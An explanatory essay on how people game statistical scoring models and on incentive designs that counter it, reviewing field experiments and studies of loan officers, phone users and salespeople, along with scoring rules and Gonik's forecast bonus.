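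The researchers then fitted two models to predict income from phone use. The standard model used data from the flat-payment weeks. The second, built to allow for gaming, also used the estimated costs, much as Hennessy and Goodhart recommend. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The second model's weight on calls was 0.54 cents each, compared with 0.63 in the standard model, but its weight on texts sent was nearly three quarters smaller.

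Finally, participants got a message offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. Some saw only this message, while others also saw the exact weights and a calculator for their earnings. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, given the person's actual income.

| What participants knew | Standard model | Model that expects gaming |
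|---|---|---|
| The goal only | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| The goal and the exact weights | $3.68 | $3.48 |

The second model's error was about 5% lower than the first's when the weights were public and almost the same when they were secret. Across all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict, its advantage was 12% with public weights and 1% with secret ones.

These gains are real but based on little data. The comparison for public weights in the table covers only 164 participant-weeks. Phone use explained about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error was unrelated to gaming. Participants who saw the weights changed their behavior roughly in the rewarded direction, but the only detectable change was that they made more calls.

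Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining, using their estimates of how hard the inputs are to game. The standard model came close to the accuracy of the one that expects gaming after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting scores on a reasoning test, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. In the loan example, too, error is lowest at the third refit and then rises. In a separate simulation with three invented inputs, the model's weights were still swinging after 1,000 rounds. Fitting on all past data instead of only the latest batch reduced the swings, but the model was still less accurate than the one that expected gaming.

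Dropping the inputs that are easiest to game, as Medicare's revised model did with some diagnoses, performed worse in these simulations. Some of those inputs were also among the most informative, so giving them a small weight worked better than leaving them out.

### Getting the cost of gaming wrong

All of these corrections require an estimate of how much people will game. In the bank example, overestimating gaming adds less error than underestimating it. If the bank thinks s is 1 and fixes the weight at 0.59, but s is really 4, its error is 0.65 instead of the 0.46 it could have had. If it prepares for 4 and s is really 1, its error is 0.37 instead of 0.29.

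Björkegren and colleagues tested a similar mistake in the simulation with invented inputs. When they assumed that gaming was twice as hard as it really was, and ignored links between inputs, their model's error rose from 1.9 to 10.8. Standard models had errors in the hundreds or thousands, though the researchers had chosen a case in which gaming does great damage.

Asking people how hard each behavior is to game is cheaper than measuring it in an experiment. Guesses by 171 people, including academics and online workers, had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a model based on those guesses performed substantially better on one of two outcomes and slightly worse on the other.

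### Secret formulas and the duty to explain

A bank might instead try to keep officers from learning the weights. Secrecy worked over a single week in Kenya, where participants who knew only the goal didn't detectably change their phone use. Over longer periods it can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. Once he had worked out the lender's rules, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

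Secrecy works even less well when staff can see a score change as they type. The officer who entered one loan five times didn't need the formula to find a version that passed. A bank that wants to hide its weights would at least have to limit how many versions staff can try.

A formula that leaks to only some people can also do more harm than a public one. Suppose every officer who knows the formula has a gaming tendency of 2. If every officer knows it, s is 0 and the bank can subtract the gaming exactly. If only half know it, they add 2w and the others add nothing, so s is 1. Total gaming halves, but at the original weight the error rises from 0 to 1. The Kenyan experiment compared people who knew everything with people who knew only the goal, so it doesn't show how damaging a partial leak would be.

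The law also limits secrecy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data. For a credit score, the lender owes this explanation to the borrower, but the loan officer can read it too. The duty may not cover the exact weights and the calculator that the Kenyan participants received. If it doesn't, the experiment overstates the losses that compliance would cause.

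Even publishing the weights reduced accuracy only moderately, by an average of 17% for standard models and 6% for models built to expect gaming. Moving from a secret standard model to a public one built to expect gaming reduced accuracy by less than 8%. At stakes like these, fear of gaming is a weak reason to refuse an explanation. The loss should be larger at higher stakes, since in Frankel and Kartik's model even the best fixed weight does worse as the stakes rise. The researchers also underestimated the loss from publishing a standard model for income and the reasoning test together, predicting 1.2% when the actual loss was 3%.

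The experiment leaves out the main benefit of disclosure. Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so every response to the published weights was gaming. But a borrower who learns which habits raise a credit score may adopt them and become safer to lend to.

### Tests on employees

None of these works tested a repaired model on employees whose pay depended on it. Frankel and Kartik, Ball, Hennessy and Goodhart, and Gamba and Hennessy offer theory, with numerical examples at most. The results on convergence and on random choice among models are proofs. The Kenyan study is the only field test, and its participants were members of the public who faced each rule for a week at a time and could earn a few dollars. A loan officer has years to learn a rule, colleagues who can teach it, and a far larger reward at stake. But an officer can also be fired for inventing an applicant's income,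 while the participants in Nairobi did not risk their jobs by sending extra texts, so it is hard to predict whether staff would game a model more or less than they did.

A large bank could find out by adapting the branch trial suggested earlier, changing the weight on one input at some branches instead of removing the score from the bonus. The average difference in what officers report would show how strongly they respond, and the differences among officers would give an estimate of s. The trial would have to run long enough for officers to notice the change and learn what it was worth to them.

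## Paying staff for something else

Even with input checks and better models, staff can still gain when a score moves. An employer can remove that gain by paying staff for repaid loans or accurate forecasts, or by paying them a fixed salary. Most of the evidence comes from banks, because a bank eventually learns which loans went bad. In most of these studies, loan officers rated borrowers partly or wholly by judgment, so the results show how pay changes what officers report, but only indirectly how it would affect a model that uses those reports.

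### From salary to commission

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies an experiment at one of the largest US commercial banks. The bank's small-business loan officers in New England had always earned fixed salaries. In 2005 the bank moved about half of them to pay that rose with the volume they lent. The officers' groups depended on which of two old personnel computer systems held their records, which had nothing to do with performance. The year before, the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions.

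Officers on the new pay plan took half as long to decide, were 31% more likely to approve a loan, and made loans that were 15% larger. The share of loans that defaulted within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%, which implies an increase from about 4.3% to 5.5%.

However, the borrowers looked safer on paper. The officers' own risk ratings improved by 0.3 standard deviations, and an outside agency's ratings improved by 0.1. The officers' ratings counted twice as much in approval decisions as before, but they did not improve predictions of default. A manager who saw only the ratings would have concluded that commission had brought in safer borrowers.

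Going back to salaries would also have had a cost. Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that about 10% of the loans made under commission probably lost money, but the average loan did not. They found it hard to say that the costs of commission, with a bonus of about 20%, outweighed the benefits. Few loans defaulted in those years, so the same lending might have looked worse in a recession.

### Pay that depends on repayment

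An alternative is to pay officers for loans that customers repay. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) tested this with experienced loan officers in India, who made more than 14,000 decisions on real applications from a large bank's files. Officers worked under one of three kinds of contract. A volume contract paid for every approval, a mild contract paid for an approval only if the borrower repaid, and a strict contract did the same but also penalized defaults.

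The strict contract raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size compared with the mild one, and officers lent only slightly less. The volume contract cut profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. To measure how much checking each contract encouraged, the researchers let officers in half of the sessions read two of an application's nine sections for free and charged them 3 rupees for each additional section. Officers checked more under the strict contract.

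Officers also rated the risk of each loan. These ratings did not affect their pay, but officers on the volume contract still rated loans up to 0.3 standard deviations safer, whatever the quality of the loan. They were more generous about the borrower's character and about harder facts such as whether earnings covered the interest. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers who wanted to approve a loan did not like to think it was a bad one. The ratings still predicted default under every contract, so calibration seems to have suffered more than discrimination. If bonuses depend on approvals, an employer may still get inflated inputs to a score after dropping it from the bonus formula.

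Paying officers for repayment works less well in practice for two reasons. First, a real bank has to wait to see who repays, and officers' checking fell by 5% to 14% when the researchers delayed payment by three months. Second, officers can't cover the loss on a bad loan. In some sessions the researchers gave officers money in advance, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers checked more and lent more cautiously, but their loans became only moderately more profitable.

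In *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, Behr, Drexler and colleagues analyzed 27,742 loans that a large international commercial lender made between 1996 and 2004. Its officers earned a monthly bonus proportional to their lending, capped at 150% of their fixed salary. The lender calculated the bonus separately for six types of loan and canceled it for any type in which more than 3% of the officer's lending, by value, was at least 30 days overdue.

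Behr and colleagues compared the same officer's behavior in the same month across loan types, some close to the 3% limit and others well below it. In the types close to the limit, officers pursued late payers harder and made more and larger new loans. They reacted well before they reached 3%, mostly in the second half of the month. They may also have screened applicants more carefully, but the evidence for this was weaker. The scheme increased lending and had no significant effect on loan performance, a much better result than the American bank got from volume pay alone.

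An overdue rate is harder to fake than an applicant's income, but officers can still lower it without lending better. If an officer has lent 100,000 euros and 3,300 euros is overdue, the rate is 3.3% and the officer loses the bonus. Lending another 15,000 euros, none of which can be 30 days late yet, lowers the rate to 2.9% and restores the bonus. The lender also took a loan out of the officer's portfolio once it was more than 60 days overdue, so a loan that was never repaid counted against the officer for only about a month.

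### Officers who know a successor will look

A bank can also change officers' incentives without changing their pay. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina where each officer both managed a business client and rated its risk every month. An officer who downgraded a long-standing client was in effect admitting to managing it badly. The bank's policy was to give each client a new officer after about three years. Of the officer-client relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months.

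Hertzberg and colleagues measured how much more often firms rated 2 defaulted than firms rated 1, the safest rating, after accounting for other banks' ratings of the same firms. The gap was 20 percentage points at the end of an officer's first year with a client, fell to zero at the end of the second, and rose to 28 points as the three-year limit approached. This improvement in the ratings also appeared among officers who ended up keeping their clients, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it.

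The officers' careers help explain why. Those who downgraded a client in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms, but the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large when a successor exposed the bad news. New officers could report problems in their first six months without hurting their own careers.

The same bank also had a rating that an algorithm computed from verifiable data such as cash flow and collateral. Its accuracy did not change as rotation approached, so officers had apparently been withholding their judgments but not verifiable facts. Rotation would therefore help most with a model that relies on officers' opinions.

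When an officer rotates out, the bank also loses knowledge of the client that is hard to write down. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point to a further problem when information is soft. If a loan goes bad around the time of a handover, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one neglected it, so both have less reason to put effort into it.

### Paying for an accurate probability

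Where someone has to state a probability, an employer can pay for its accuracy. The usual method charges the forecaster for the squared error of each forecast. If the true chance is p and the salesperson reports q, the average charge is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The salesperson can't change the first term by misreporting, and the second is zero only for an honest report. If a deal has a 30% chance of closing, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting either 10% or 50%.

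These differences are small, so the bonus has to be large to outweigh other motives. Suppose a salesperson earns a $5,000 commission if a deal closes, and reporting a 50% chance would get them a specialist who raises the actual chance from 30% to 40%. Exaggerating then adds $500 to the expected commission and 0.04 to the expected squared error. If the accuracy bonus is a fixed sum minus that sum times the squared error, the sum would have to be $12,500 per deal to cancel the gain.

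A bonus that large creates a worse problem. A salesperson who reports 30% and works on the deal can expect $11,375, made up of $9,875 in accuracy bonus and $1,500 in commission. One who reports 0% and stops returning the customer's calls gets the full $12,500 bonus. In this example, abandoning the deal pays better than pursuing it whenever the accuracy bonus is above about $7,100. A smaller bonus removes the incentive to abandon the deal but doesn't stop the exaggeration.

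The company can avoid the conflict by assigning specialists on some other basis, so that no one gains by exaggerating. It can also pay the accuracy bonus to an analyst who has no influence on the deal.

Paying staff for accuracy is an even weaker incentive when the predicted event is rare. The European bank's loan officers cut the average default estimate for initially rejected applications from 5.4% to 4.8%. If 5.4% was right, the lower estimate raises the average squared error by only 0.000036. For a charge based on that error to outweigh a fee of 50 euros, the bank would have to set it at about 1.4 million euros times the squared error on each loan.

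### Gonik's bonus for sales and forecasts

Companies can also ask for a forecast of total sales instead of a probability for each deal. In 1978 Gonik described a bonus, used in IBM's Brazilian operations, that rewards both selling and forecasting. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, gives its general form. If the salesperson forecasts F and sells x, the pay is

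β + αF − u(F − x) if x is at most F, and
β + αF + v(x − F) if x is more than F,

where u is larger than α and α is larger than v. Each unit in the forecast earns α, provided the salesperson sells it. A unit beyond the forecast earns only v, and a missing unit costs u.

Suppose α is $100, u is $150, v is $50 and the fixed part β is zero (these rates are invented, not IBM's). The table shows the pay for each combination of forecast and sales.

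| Forecast | Sells 80 | Sells 100 | Sells 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units | $8,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 units | $7,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 120 units | $6,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |

A salesperson who will sell 100 units earns $10,000 by forecasting 100, and $9,000 by forecasting 80 or 120. Selling more pays more whatever the forecast was, so nobody gains by giving up a sale to make the forecast come true.

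Salespeople rarely know exactly how much they will sell. Chen compares choosing a forecast to a shopkeeper's decision about how much stock to order before demand is known. With the rates above, a salesperson who doesn't mind risk does best by forecasting the median, the figure that sales are equally likely to exceed or miss. If u rises to $200, the best forecast is one that sales will miss only a third of the time. More cautious salespeople forecast lower still. A finance director who adds up the forecasts therefore needs to know the bonus rates to interpret them.

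The bonus also gives salespeople a reason to delay orders. A salesperson who has already sold the 100 units forecast for this quarter earns $50 for selling one more now, but would earn $100 for selling the same unit next quarter if the next forecast includes it.

Gonik reported that the scheme worked well at IBM. Chen's calculations suggest that a choice between two ordinary pay plans would do better. For example, a company could offer $6,000 plus $40 a unit, or $2,000 plus $80 a unit. The plans pay the same at 100 units, so a salesperson who expects to sell 80 should take the higher salary, and one who expects to sell 130 should take the higher commission. The company learns from the choice what kind of market to expect. The higher commission also gives salespeople in a good market a stronger reason to work, whereas under Gonik's bonus they work equally hard in good markets and bad ones.

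Some companies also need to know how uncertain sales are, for instance to decide how much spare stock to hold. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* shows that pay designed to draw out this information may have to fall as sales rise over some range. A salesperson could then earn more by turning away an order.

### Tests of forecast bonuses

Lisa Scheele and Ulrich Thonemann tested forecast incentives with a global pharmaceutical company and in the laboratory, according to the University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy*. Salespeople's forecasts are often too high because they want plenty of stock to sell and someone else pays for what is left over. In the company pilot, rewarding accuracy made salespeople take forecasts more seriously and could make the forecasts more accurate, though the university does not report by how much.

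In the laboratory, the schemes that worked best penalized forecasts that were too high more than forecasts that were too low. The researchers' model also allowed for people's dislike of lying, which reduces how much an employer has to pay for honesty. An employer needs to know whether its staff tend to forecast too high or too low before it copies the scheme. A heavier penalty on high forecasts would be a mistake where salespeople already guess low, as they did at the consulting firm that compared its salespeople with a model.

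### Separating the forecast from the target

A simpler approach is to stop using forecasts to set pay. Jensen (2003) argues that companies teach managers to lie by using budgets as targets. Suppose a salesperson expects to sell 100 units and gets a $5,000 bonus for meeting a target based on their own forecast. Forecasting 80 makes the bonus almost certain. If the company instead pays $50 per unit sold, the expected pay is $5,000 whatever the forecast. Jensen says such purely linear pay gives people no reason to lie or game the system.

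He also believes that fixing the problem could sometimes raise productivity by 50% to 100%, though he grants there is little evidence on the costs of budget targets. The measured gains are smaller. At the contact lens manufacturer that Misra and Nair studied, revenue rose 9%, or about $1 million a month, after a pay plan without quotas started in 2009, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Bonuses Versus Commissions (2013)* describes a drug company where productivity rose after 458 sales territories moved from quota bonuses to commissions. Both results are about sales, so they don't show whether forecasts improved.

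Linear pay removes the reason to distort a forecast only if the person who makes it has nothing else to gain from it. The European bank's loan officers earned a fee on each loan, yet they still changed ratings to get applications past the cut-off. A salesperson on a flat commission still wants a high win probability if it brings in a specialist to help with the deal. To remove such incentives completely, the company would have to allocate help and grant approvals without using the score, which would then have little purpose.

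### A rating that nobody signs

The main objection to separation is that people may neglect a number that doesn't affect them. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied a large state-owned bank in China. Before a reform in 2002 and 2003, groups of loan officers rated borrowers from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), and no individual was responsible for a rating. After the reform, the officer who produced a rating signed it, and the bank could hold that officer liable for bad loans that resulted from an inaccurate rating.

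The table gives the share of loans that borrowers repaid in full and on time. It leaves out ratings 1 and 2, which the bank had given to only four loans before the reform.

| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
| 8 (safest) | 61.7% | 100% |

Before the reform, borrowers with a rating of 6 repaid less reliably than those with a 3. The AUC, calculated from the bank's loan counts at all eight ratings, was 0.51 before the reform, hardly better than chance, and 0.69 after it. Before the reform, firms that had defaulted in the previous year also received better ratings than otherwise similar firms.

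Some of the improvement may have other causes. China's economy was booming, borrowers' finances improved, and the bank made nine times as many loans in the later period. But the average rating got slightly worse even though borrowers got stronger, which suggests that the earlier ratings were inflated. The ratings also had a greater effect on interest rates in the later period, especially in coastal provinces, where banks faced more competition and had better-trained staff.

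This evidence supports holding staff accountable for accuracy rather than paying them for good ratings. After the reform, an officer whose loans had a repayment rate 20 percentage points higher was about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted. An organization could apply the same idea to a model by naming the person responsible for each input and comparing that person's entries with later outcomes. Some officers might then rate borrowers too harshly, since nobody blames them for preventing a good loan.

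### When weak incentives are best

The loan experiments fit an older argument about jobs with several parts. Agarwal and Ben-David explain that Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used the term *multitasking* for the problem that people shift effort from unrewarded work to rewarded work.

Suppose a salaried loan officer spends 30 hours a week making loans and 10 checking borrowers' information. An hour of lending earns the bank 100 euros. An hour of checking saves it 150 euros in losses, but nobody can trace the saving to the officer. The week is worth 4,500 euros to the bank. If the bank starts paying a commission on loans, the officer has a reason to spend all 40 hours on lending, and the week would be worth only 4,000 euros. The commission would have to get the officer to work five more hours to make up the difference.

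A salary, or a very small bonus, is therefore best when the unmeasured work is valuable and staff will do a reasonable amount of it without extra pay. If officers on a salary do little of anything, the bank may gain more from the extra lending that commission brings than it loses from weaker checking. At the American bank, commission halved the time officers took to decide. Agarwal and Ben-David count this as an efficiency gain, but the higher defaults suggest that some of the time saved had been useful.

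The bank could also split the job, so that one person earns commission for finding borrowers and another, on a salary, enters and checks the borrowers' data. Strong incentives then do less harm because the person on commission no longer controls the inputs. The second reviewer described earlier is a partial version of this.

An employer that does want a strong incentive can at least attach it to the measure that is hardest to distort. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives (2004)* examines how firms choose measures for bonuses, using data on the pay of car dealership managers. The firms seem to base the most important bonus on the best available measure, judged by how much it varies for reasons outside the manager's control, how badly it distorts effort and how easily the manager can manipulate it.
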